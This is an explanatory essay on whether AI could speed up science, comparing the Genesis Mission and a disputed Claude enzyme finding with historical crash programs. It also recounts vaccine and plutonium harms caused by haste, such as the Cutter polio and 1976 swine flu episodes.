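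A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he said the announced finding matched that work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing, and had used Anthropic's models for three of them. Mestre wondered whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or partly drawn on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

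Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have said. But even Anthropic's account doesn't show that AI did four years of work in 21 hours, because the Copenhagen team had spent its years studying what the agents had only found to be worth studying. If the new system turns out to be useful, the time from the repeats to a working tool will test Amodei's forecast much better than the search did. For CRISPR, that took about 25 years.

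### The Genesis Mission

Some people now want to organize AI for science as a crash program. Ding calls for an "Information Manhattan Project" to connect automated laboratories and share their results, including failures. In November 2025, US President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

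| Date | Funding |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | 278 first projects, with $293 million available |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion in commitments across more than 15 agencies |
| October 2026 | 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total |

The $5 billion comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) and includes funding opportunities that agencies have not yet awarded. For comparison, Warp Speed had committed about $13 billion within eight months.

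The mission looks more like the OSRD, with its thousands of contracts, than like the Manhattan Project. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Their subjects range from space weather to rare-earth metals. The largest project, at $60 million over three years, is meant to help deliver nuclear facilities faster. But the mission has no single product, and no customer like the wartime military is waiting to use the results.

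So far the government has mostly shown what it is funding. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes Darío Gil, who runs the mission, saying the teams "have already demonstrated what is possible," but it describes what the projects will build and gives no figure for time saved.

The Genesis Mission's official goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), which is about 7 percent growth a year. That doubling is far below the tenfold gain that Amodei expects in biology. Zhang writes that Gil disputes reports that his office has diverted other research money to the mission. If it has, a fair count of the gains would have to subtract what that research would have found.

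Some of the awards pay for measurements as well as software. One team will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI systems have more data to learn from. The White House's science office accepts in *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) that "we will still need human hands to build the instrument or prototype."

### Early days or a real limit

Very few projects have gone from an AI system's idea to a finished product. In 2025, Insilico's scientists wrote that no AI-discovered drug had yet passed all its clinical trials. Two different explanations fit the small gains so far.

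An optimist can point out that Insilico chose rentosertib's target around 2019 or 2020, with far weaker AI than exists now. The company says it has since cut its average time to a drug candidate to 13 months, and it named nine candidates in the first eight months of 2026. If those take as long as rentosertib to get through trials, regulators will approve them around 2035. Approvals over the next several years will therefore mostly reflect the AI of the early 2020s.

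A skeptic can reply that the faster step was never the main problem, since cutting it from 18 months to 13 saves five months in a project of more than ten years. Better AI would shorten the rest only if it led to smaller trials, fewer failures or quicker decisions, and Insilico had strong commercial reasons to find such savings. James Manyika, a Google executive who is hopeful about AI in science, writes in an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that the field's disappointments include computer-simulated breakthroughs that didn't hold up in reality.

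Phase II results should help decide between these views years before approvals do. If drugs from newer AI systems pass phase II 60 or 70 percent of the time, AI will have learned to predict what helps patients, and companies could skip many of the trials that now fail. If the rate stays near 40 percent, they will still have to run most of those trials to find out which drugs work.

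## Well-funded programs that did not get faster

Accounts of crash programs usually leave out the failures. People cite the atomic bomb, radar and the mRNA vaccines because they worked, so these examples are a poor guide to what money and urgency usually achieve. Some of the AI-designed drugs now in trials will fail too, and a fair account of what AI has done for medicine will have to include them.

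The famous programs may have been fast mainly because somebody had picked problems that were ready to be solved. That possibility is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI labor. Skeptics say the programs were fast because their organizers paid early and overlapped the stages, while optimists search the same histories for months that better thinking could have saved.

### How picking successes misleads

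Suppose governments start 100 crash programs. In 30 of them the basic science is ready, and each has an 80 percent chance of success. In the other 70 it isn't ready, and the chance is 10 percent. On average, 24 programs in the first group succeed and 7 in the second, or 31 in all. Anyone who hears only about those 31 will think crash programs always work.

Now suppose all 100 programs used parallel routes and at-risk work. A historian who studied only the 31 successes would find these methods in every one and might credit them for the success, but the 69 failures used them too. The methods may still have helped, but to find out, the historian would have to compare programs that used them with similar programs that didn't.

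The OSRD also chose its problems partly by how soon it could solve them. Gross and Sampat write that Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because the bomb had "a better chance of being developed during this war." They also warn that much of the agency's history comes from people who helped run it and had their own views on postwar science policy.

The economists Gross and Sampat point out in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023) that the Manhattan Project has served as a model for the Apollo program, the war on cancer and climate research. Even Warp Speed is a selective example of the American response to COVID-19, because the government set up no similar program for diagnostic tests, treatments or making schools safer.

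### Whether the science was ready

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina argue that the bomb required very little new nuclear physics. The project had a well-defined problem and could rely on about half a century of earlier research. After the first test, everyone involved knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina think a crash program would be much riskier in a field whose principles are still unknown.

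They slightly overstate the case. The OSRD had to pay universities to work out basic facts about fission, and both xenon and plutonium-240 caused serious trouble later. But physicists could explain those problems with existing theory once they had the measurements.

The wartime vaccine programs allow a better comparison, because the same agency, the OSRD, worked on several diseases at once. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) reports that scientists already understood the basics of influenza before the war, and that within two years of the OSRD starting work, the country could make 10 million doses for the Army. For anthrax, too little basic research existed, and the wartime effort fell short. This suggests that existing knowledge made the difference, though two diseases can't prove it.

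### Synthetic penicillin

Chemists wanted to make penicillin without mold because the mold produced very little of the drug, and the product was expensive and full of impurities (Short 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*). Chemists in Britain and the United States were optimistic, and some promised results within months.

TIME's *Penicillin Synthesis* estimates that a thousand chemists in 39 laboratories spent $20 million trying to synthesize penicillin during the war. For comparison, the OSRD authorized $24.7 million for all its medical research contracts, though many of the companies working on penicillin paid their own costs.

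The chemists first had to work out penicillin's structure. In late 1943, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford proposed that it contained an unusual ring of four atoms, a beta-lactam ring. Chemists at the drug company Merck couldn't confirm this, and X-ray studies at Oxford didn't settle the question until January 1945. Even then, nobody had a good way to build the ring, which broke apart easily under the usual methods.

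By December 1945 there was still no practical way to synthesize penicillin, and the US government withdrew its support. A team under the biochemist Vincent du Vigneaud did make some, as TIME's *Man-Made Penicillin* reported, but not by a method a factory could use.

Meanwhile, companies learned to grow the mold in deep tanks. Monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough to treat roughly 650,000 patients a month. The synthesis program may have slowed this work, although parallel routes usually protect a program against failure. According to Gross and Sampat, the possibility of a synthetic drug allegedly made some companies reluctant to build plants for the natural one.

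### The search for a malaria drug

Malaria research took more than a fifth of the OSRD's medical budget, or about $5.5 million. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 had cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. The program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Its best discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war.

The Army instead used atabrine, a German drug sold in the United States since the early 1930s. Doctors had worried that it was too toxic, but further research showed that it was safe enough and identified the right doses. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944. Sampat quotes the historian James Baxter, who wrote that if this had been known in 1941, the quinine shortage would have seemed "a subject of no concern."

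One effective drug was already on the market, and German chemists had made another, chloroquine, in 1934 but set it aside as too toxic. An AI system that had read all the existing research would have found both drugs, along with the mistaken warnings about them. Researchers would still have had to give people the drugs at different doses to learn which warnings were wrong.

### A plane that never flew

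In 1946, the US Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear-powered bomber meant to stay in the air for days without refueling. A study group at MIT estimated in 1948 that developing it would take about 15 years and more than $1 billion. The government paid General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to develop two kinds of engine in parallel.

General Electric ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor in 1956, but only on the ground. The Air Force also flew a converted bomber 47 times with a small reactor on board to test the shielding, but ordinary engines powered the plane. President John F. Kennedy canceled the nuclear aircraft program in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, before any plane had flown on nuclear power.

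The crew needed shielding from the reactor. If one layer of material halves the radiation, reducing it a thousandfold takes about ten layers, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Even when engineers put the shielding where it protected the crew most, it was still heavy. A crash would also have scattered radioactive material.

The Navy faced the same problem and had its first nuclear submarine at sea by January 1955. A submarine can carry a heavy shield, and it gains more than a plane does from an engine that needs no air. By 1961, long-range missiles could do most of what the Air Force had wanted from a nuclear-powered bomber. Better analysis would probably have led the government to cancel the plane sooner, which would have saved money but not produced a useful plane.

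### Two campaigns against cancer

Scientists knew by the 1960s that viruses caused some cancers in chickens and mice. In 1964, Congress gave the National Cancer Institute $10 million to look for viruses that caused human leukemia, in the hope of making a vaccine. Officials planned the work with charts like those used for weapons programs. The program soon expanded to other cancers, and by the mid-1970s it was spending more than $50 million a year.

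The program didn't find a virus that caused the common human cancers, and the institute wound it down around the end of the decade. Its managers had planned the steps toward a vaccine before anyone knew whether such a virus existed.

In January 1971, President Richard Nixon called for fighting cancer with the kind of concentrated effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon." That December, he signed the National Cancer Act, which authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976.

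Instead, the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Cancer turned out to be many diseases with different causes, and researchers in 1971 knew very little about the genes involved. They also had no quick way to tell whether a treatment worked. Doctors often judge cancer treatments by how many patients are alive after five years, so testing one idea and then an improved version can take a decade.

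### Forty years without an HIV vaccine

In April 1984, US Health Secretary Margaret Heckler announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first small American trial began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped. In 1997, President Bill Clinton set a goal of developing a working vaccine within a decade, but there is still no approved HIV vaccine.

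Money was not the main problem for HIV vaccine research. From 2006 to 2018, governments, charities and companies together spent roughly $850 million a year on it, about $11 billion in all. That is close to the $13 billion the US government had committed to Warp Speed by the end of 2020, although much of Warp Speed's money went to manufacturing. The table lists some of the largest HIV vaccine trials.

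| Trial | Volunteers | Year of main result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX, mostly in North America | 5,400 | 2003 | No protection |
| Step, mostly in the Americas | 3,000 | 2007 | No protection, and possibly a higher risk of infection for some men |
| RV144, Thailand | 16,400 | 2009 | 31 percent efficacy |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 5,400 | 2020 | No protection |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2,600 | 2021 | 25 percent efficacy, which could be due to chance |
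| Mosaico, Americas and Europe | 3,900 | 2023 | No protection |

The South African trial tested a version of the Thai vaccine adapted to the local form of the virus. Eleven years after the first encouraging result, researchers learned that this next attempt had failed.

### Why COVID-19 was easier

The HIV and COVID-19 efforts shared many people and methods. The NIH center that helped design Moderna's vaccine grew out of the search for an HIV vaccine. Janssen used the same type of carrier virus in its COVID-19 vaccine and in the HIV vaccines tested in the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials. The United States authorized the COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021, and Imbokodo failed that August. Janssen had similar money and skills for both, so the difference in outcome must lie largely in the viruses.

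| | SARS-CoV-2 in 2020 | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Natural recovery | Most people cleared the virus within weeks | Almost nobody clears it |
| What a vaccine has to do | Prevent illness | Prevent lasting infection |
| Variety | Most versions of the virus were very similar | The virus varies widely, even within one patient |
| Target protein | Researchers already knew how to stabilize the spike | Sugars cover much of the protein, and researchers lacked a detailed picture of a stable version until 2013 |
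| Share of placebo group counted as cases | 0.93 percent in less than three months in Pfizer's trial | 0.90 percent in about three and a half years in the Thai trial |

People who recovered from COVID-19 showed that the immune system could beat the virus, so vaccine designers could try to produce a similar response. Very few people's immune systems have beaten HIV, so designers have few examples to copy. HIV also inserts its genes into the DNA of immune cells, where it can lie dormant for years, so a vaccine that only slowed the virus might not be enough.

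HIV also changes so fast that antibodies against one version often don't work against the next. Some patients develop antibodies that work against many versions, but usually only after years of infection, and by then the virus in their own bodies has generally changed enough to escape them. The COVID-19 vaccines faced a much easier problem at first, although later variants weakened their protection too.

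Feedback was much slower in the Thai trial, which took more than ten times as long as the other trial to record almost the same share of cases in its placebo group (last row of the table). More volunteers would have shortened the wait, but researchers still wouldn't have known which vaccine to test.

Testing many candidates at once won't help much either if no current method can produce the right antibodies. CureVac's COVID-19 candidate failed too, but several different approaches to a COVID-19 vaccine worked.

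### What better ideas might have changed

An optimist about AI can answer that extra thinking would help these programs most, because a program that has plenty of money and still gets nowhere for 40 years may need a better idea. The table sorts the main obstacles.

| Obstacle | Example | What better thinking might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Missing basic knowledge | Human cancer viruses | Suggested better experiments |
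| Missing technique | Synthetic penicillin | Found the technique sooner |
| No quick measure of success | Cancer treatment | Helped find early signs that predict survival |
| Slow feedback | HIV trials | Reduced the number of failed trials |
| A goal that physics made impractical | Nuclear-powered plane | Led the government to stop sooner |
| A target that evolves | HIV | Found parts of the virus that can't easily change |

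Penicillin is the optimists' best example. The MIT chemist John Sheehan began trying to synthesize it in 1948, when others thought this was impossible, according to The Scientist's *John C. Sheehan*. He succeeded in 1957, after developing a much gentler way to close the ring. If he had ten helpers throughout, the work took about 100 person-years. A thousand wartime chemists would have put in ten times as much labor in a single year.

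Sheehan had advantages they lacked, since he had worked on the wartime program and started with a known structure. Still, a better technique mattered more than a larger staff. If AI labor could have found that technique in 1944, the synthesis program might have succeeded. But soldiers probably wouldn't have gotten penicillin any sooner, because the mold was already producing it in quantity. Even after 1957, companies kept growing natural penicillin because it was cheaper.

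An HIV vaccine is a more important test. Researchers are trying to guide the immune system toward making rare, useful antibodies with a series of different injections. In one small trial, the first injection produced the right kind of early immune cells in 35 of 36 people. Researchers can measure this response in weeks instead of waiting years for infections, so they can try many designs. AI labor could help a lot with the designs, but researchers will eventually have to count infections to learn whether the finished vaccine works.

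Several of these programs also produced useful results later. Research on synthetic penicillin helped chemists make new versions of the drug in the 1950s, and chloroquine became a leading malaria treatment after the war. Cancer virus research helped biologists discover that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when they malfunction. It also gave scientists tools they used to identify HIV in 1983, only two years after doctors first reported AIDS.

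These results were valuable, so it would be unfair to call the programs complete failures. But Gross and Sampat call the malaria and synthetic penicillin programs "nominally failures" during the war, which seems right because a crash program is supposed to deliver by a deadline, and soldiers got no benefit from drugs that arrived afterward.

Sometimes another method met the need first. Mold supplied the penicillin, atabrine treated the malaria, and missiles replaced the nuclear-powered bomber. For HIV, drugs have done much of what people wanted from a vaccine. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, became infected. Developing the drug was a very different scientific problem, so its success is little evidence of how hard a vaccine is to make.

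### What a fair sample would look like

To find out how often crash programs work, a researcher would need to choose programs without looking at their results. One rule might be to include every program since 1940 that a government gave a large budget, an urgent goal and a target date. The list would have to include programs that officials quietly closed, and the target dates would have to come from documents written when each program began.

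For each program, the researcher would record how much scientists already knew, how long a test took, whether the organizers used parallel routes or at-risk work, and the promised and actual completion dates. Including ordinary programs on similar problems would also help, since a crash program can miss its deadline and still finish years sooner than it otherwise would have.

Existing counts don't do this. Sampat cites a calculation by the researcher Kendall Hoyt that wartime work helped produce new or improved vaccines for 10 of the 28 vaccine-preventable diseases identified in the twentieth century. But such a list includes only diseases for which someone has made a vaccine, so it leaves out diseases that still have none, such as HIV.

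The OSRD's records may be the best place to start. Sampat and Gross have compiled 2,254 of its contracts with 461 contractors, chosen without regard to whether the work succeeded. They used the data to study patents and the later direction of American research. Nobody seems to have checked which contracts met their wartime goals on time, or compiled a similar list of crash programs since.

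## Harm done by haste

Some crash programs meet their deadlines with a product that harms the people who use it. In early 1942, the US Army was vaccinating its troops against yellow fever in case they had to fight in the tropics. The vaccine caused jaundice in about 50,000 soldiers that year.

### The yellow fever vaccine of 1942

The makers mixed the vaccine with human serum, the liquid part of blood, to keep it stable. Some of the serum came from people who carried hepatitis B. Nobody identified that virus until the 1960s, so no laboratory could test for it.

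Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues (1944), in *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States*, used case records to link the jaundice to harmful lots of vaccine. The Army then switched to a vaccine without serum. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987) describes blood tests done in 1985 on 597 men who had served in 1942. Nearly all the men who had developed jaundice showed signs of past hepatitis B, compared with about one in eight of those who had received vaccine without serum. *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* estimates that another 280,000 people probably caught the virus without anyone noticing. Counts of the visible cases differ, and *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* gives only about 27,000.

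There had been clear warnings about the serum. In England, 89 of about 3,100 people vaccinated by 1938 had developed jaundice, and the doctors in charge concluded the next year that a virus had probably come from a serum donor. In one area of Brazil in 1939, a single lot of vaccine gave jaundice to about 27 percent of the people who received it. Its serum came from nine healthy donors with no history of jaundice, and the makers had filtered the serum twice and heated it.

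According to *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* (2013), a thorough search of the literature would have prevented the Army epidemic, because doctors had published reports of hepatitis after vaccination as early as 1885. That is easier to see in hindsight, since 1.3 million Brazilians had received a similar vaccine by June 1939 with no reported jaundice, and officials could reasonably have blamed a few bad lots. But they knew of the danger and a possible way to avoid it, and the war gave them a reason not to stop and make the change.

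The soldiers' jaundice appeared 14 to 15 weeks after vaccination, according to *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses*, so a short trial would have missed it. Even the two months of follow-up that the FDA required for COVID-19 vaccines would have ended too soon.

### Live virus in the Cutter polio vaccine

In April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it within hours, as *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’* recounts. Manufacturers made the vaccine by growing dangerous polio virus and killing it with formaldehyde, but at Cutter Laboratories in California, some of the virus survived.

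*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports about 120,000 contaminated doses, most of them given to young schoolchildren. The virus then spread to their families and neighbors. It left 164 people severely paralyzed and killed 10. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a higher figure of 200 people permanently disabled.

Doctors found the cause quickly because the pattern was so unusual. Paralysis began 4 to 10 days after vaccination, usually in the injected arm. Idaho normally had about 11 polio cases between April and June. That year it had 88, and investigators linked 84 of them to the vaccine. Cutter withdrew its vaccine 15 days after it was licensed.

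*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book by the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, says the manufacturers didn't fully understand how to kill the poliovirus. The government had also relaxed its checks. Three laboratories tested every lot before the 1954 field trial, but after the vaccine was licensed, officials relied mainly on the manufacturers' own records.

Testing a small sample can easily miss a little live virus. Suppose a lot of 100,000 doses fills 100 liters and contains one live virus particle per liter. Around 100 children would receive live virus, but a test of half a liter would have about a 61 percent chance of finding none. The laboratory would have to test three liters to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the virus. Testing that much would require more monkeys and money, but not necessarily more time.

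In 1954, Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, found that samples of Cutter's polio vaccine paralyzed monkeys. She told her superiors, but the experts who recommended licensing the vaccine never heard about her finding.

### Why trials miss rare side effects

The Cutter vaccine harmed so many people that doctors noticed within two weeks. A much rarer harm can escape even a large, careful trial. If a side effect strikes each person with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* people gets it is:

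(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a side effect occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* vaccinated people falls to 5 percent when *n* × *p* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which takes 3 ÷ *n* as a rough upper limit on the rate of an unseen side effect. A trial with no cases among 20,000 vaccinated people rules out only rates above about 1 in 6,700.

A side effect that strikes one person in 100,000 would cause an average of 0.2 cases in a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people, so there is an 82 percent chance that nobody in the trial would have it. Researchers would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. One case would prove little, since people also fall ill for other reasons.

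### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In early 1976, a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. The government decided that spring to vaccinate the whole country. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) attributes part of the hurry to the way flu vaccine was made. Companies grew it in fertilized eggs and had just finished that year's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they couldn't start again for several months.

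The 1976 swine flu program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. It also set up a center to look for side effects, and by December officials were seeing more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. They stopped the program on December 16. Later studies put the risk at roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

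The table shows why only a huge program could reveal this. It covers the first six weeks after vaccination and uses an assumed normal rate of 1.5 cases of the syndrome per 100,000 people each year.

| People vaccinated | Cases that would have happened anyway | Extra cases from the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 1.7 | 10 |
| 45 million | 78 | 450 |

Researchers had tested the vaccine in the largest flu vaccine trials held up to that time, and older flu vaccines had a good safety record. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports that most later estimates for flu vaccines are consistent with no added risk. So it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted the problem.

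The decision to start vaccinating people was more open to question. One government adviser wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread, which would have kept most of the time gained by early manufacturing without exposing anyone to side effects. Officials feared the virus would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. That worry seems fair, since ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of the population. But the pandemic never came, so the people who were paralyzed had taken the risk for no benefit.

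Sencer, who led the Center for Disease Control at the time and lost his job over the program, still thought in 2006 that overreacting was better than doing too little. He and Millar were defending their own decision, though they admitted it deserves serious debate.

### Heart inflammation and blood clots after COVID-19 vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccines went through much larger trials, but the rule of three applied to them too. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, turned out to be a rare side effect of the mRNA vaccines, mostly in young men and teenage boys after the second dose. In the United States, doctors reported it after about one in 10,000 second doses of Pfizer's vaccine given to boys aged 16 and 17. Most patients recovered quickly.

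A trial's total size can be misleading when a side effect is concentrated in one group. Pfizer vaccinated 1,131 children aged 12 to 15 in its trial, about half of them boys. With no cases among some 570 boys, the rate in boys could still have been as high as 1 in 190.

Israel, which vaccinated its population early, was among the first countries to see the pattern. In June 2021, its health ministry reported 275 cases of myocarditis among more than 5 million vaccinated people. American officials saw it by comparing reports from doctors and patients with the number of cases normally expected at each age.

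Blood clots after the Janssen vaccine were rarer still. On April 13, 2021, US officials paused its use after six women developed clots in the veins of the brain together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. About 7 million people had received the vaccine. Six ordinary clots would have attracted no attention, but this combination was unusual enough for six cases to stand out. Doctors in Europe had noticed the same combination in March after AstraZeneca's vaccine. The final US rate was about four cases per million Janssen doses, and roughly one patient in seven died.

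In Janssen's trial, a 25-year-old man who had received the vaccine developed a clot in the brain. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Operation Warp Speed’s $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine* mentions that the company paused the trial in the fall of 2020 because of a safety concern. Investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine was to blame, and the trial resumed. At a rate of four cases per million, a trial with about 22,000 vaccinated people had less than a 10 percent chance of producing any. Better analysis might have marked this case as suspicious, but it couldn't have shown how common the problem was.

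### Two vaccines in one Baltimore plant

In April 2020, FDA inspectors found that employees at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore lacked training and that the plant did too little to keep products from contaminating each other. The government still gave Emergent a $628 million contract the next month, when spare manufacturing capacity was scarce.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) is a report by Democrats on the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. They had political reasons to criticize a Trump administration contract, but much of the report quotes the companies' own messages. In June 2020, an Emergent executive wrote that "room to improve is a huge understatement" for the quality systems at the company's plant. Production of AstraZeneca's vaccine began there in late July, before Emergent had fixed all the faults.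 Most of the temporary workers had little or no experience making medicines.

Emergent BioSolutions had already agreed to make Janssen's vaccine in the same plant. Both vaccines contained live viruses, so traces of one could spoil the other. In a letter to the FDA, *Emergent Manufacturing Operations Baltimore, LLC’s Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2021), the company wrote that because of the urgent need, "the decision was made to manufacture both drug substances at full-scale immediately."

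On March 5, 2021, a routine test of a Janssen batch gave an abnormal result. A representative of Janssen's parent company told congressional staff that AstraZeneca's virus had contaminated the batch because workers hadn't decontaminated properly or disposed of waste correctly. The government moved AstraZeneca's vaccine out of the plant and stopped production of Janssen's for more than three months. The table combines the subcommittee's figures with its later update, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

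| What happened to the vaccine | Doses |
|---|---|
| Failed for poor quality in late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| Expired while waiting for clearance | 60 million |
| Made after production resumed, then rejected | 225 million |
| Cleared by the FDA | 180 million |

Only about a quarter of the doses were usable. The 525 million wasted doses were more than the 487 million the government expected from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen combined by the end of May 2021.

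No contaminated doses reached the public, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, so the final tests worked. The harm was delay, mostly for countries still short of vaccine. Emergent pointed out, according to Good Morning America, that it and Janssen's parent company had reported the bad batch themselves. But a month earlier, according to the congressional report, Emergent's employees had removed warning tags from two containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant.

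### Accidents and waste from making plutonium

Two Los Alamos physicists died after accidents with the same plutonium core. Harry Daghlian was working alone at night in August 1945 when he dropped a heavy block, and Louis Slotin's hand slipped during a demonstration in May 1946. Each accident set off a brief chain reaction. Daghlian died 25 days later and Slotin nine days later. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand and used remote controls. Both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender, so the war can't fully explain the risks the men took, but the laboratory had kept its wartime habits.

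Hanford's builders put the radioactive waste from making plutonium into underground steel tanks that were meant to be temporary. The site eventually had 177 tanks holding about 56 million gallons. Dozens have probably leaked, and the remaining cleanup is estimated to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, compared with $390 million for Hanford itself through 1945. Most of the waste dates from the Cold War, so wartime haste caused only part of the problem. Later managers had decades to replace the oldest tanks and often put it off.

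The Soviet plant at Mayak, which made the plutonium for the 1949 test, did far more harm to its neighbors. From 1949 it dumped liquid waste into the Techa River, where villagers got their drinking water. Officials eventually moved about 7,500 people away. In 1957, a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed, which forced roughly 10,000 more people to leave. Dumping waste saved Mayak's managers time, but the Soviet schedule doesn't account for the illness it caused downstream.

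### Paying for safety, and the price of delay

The proximity fuze shows that a fast program can also be careful if it spends enough. The fuze laboratory set a limit of one muzzle explosion per million rounds. At that limit, firing all 22 million wartime fuzes would have caused about 22 muzzle explosions.

*APL and the VT Fuze* describes one of the safety devices, a switch containing a drop of mercury. The drop kept the detonator from firing until the shell's spin pushed the mercury through a porous wall. The laboratory bought the purest mercury on the market and distilled it again. Inspectors handled sample switches roughly to see whether they would break.

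Testing parts separately makes very low accident rates easier to prove. Suppose a fuze has two independent safety devices, and an accident requires both to fail. If each fails less than once in 1,000 times, accidents happen less than once in a million rounds. By the rule of three, engineers can check each device with 3,000 tests without a failure, instead of firing 3 million shells. This works only when they know which failure to look for. The people who tested the swine flu vaccine did not know to look for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

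More caution also harms people. Polio paralyzed about 18,000 Americans in 1954, over 100 times as many as the Cutter vaccine severely paralyzed. Britain, which had thousands of polio cases a year according to *‘A matter of commonsense’*, didn't start vaccinating until 1956. In January 2021, COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people can learn from it. A few more weeks of testing in April 1955 would probably have exposed the live virus in Cutter's vaccine, and would have done little harm because polio peaked in late summer. Regulators would have learned almost nothing from another month of COVID-19 trials about a side effect that affects four people in a million.

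### Which mistakes better thinking could have caught

| Harm | What people knew beforehand | What could have revealed or prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis from yellow fever vaccine | Earlier outbreaks pointed to human serum | Reading the reports and removing the serum |
| Live virus in polio vaccine | Samples had paralyzed monkeys | Larger tests of every lot |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976 | Nothing specific | Millions of vaccinations |
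| Myocarditis and clots | At most one unexplained case | Hundreds of thousands of vaccinations or more |
| Contamination in Baltimore | Inspectors had found the faults | Fixing them before production |

AI labor might have prevented the hepatitis epidemic by finding the English and Brazilian reports and asking why the vaccine still contained serum. It might also have designed better tests for live polio virus. In Baltimore, though, the FDA, both vaccine companies and Emergent's own executives already knew the plant wasn't ready, so another warning would have helped only if somebody had been willing to stop production.

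AI labor could spot rare side effects sooner by reading doctors' reports as they arrived and noticing odd combinations, but only after cases had occurred. At four clots per million doses, about 750,000 people must receive the vaccine for a 95 percent chance of at least one case.
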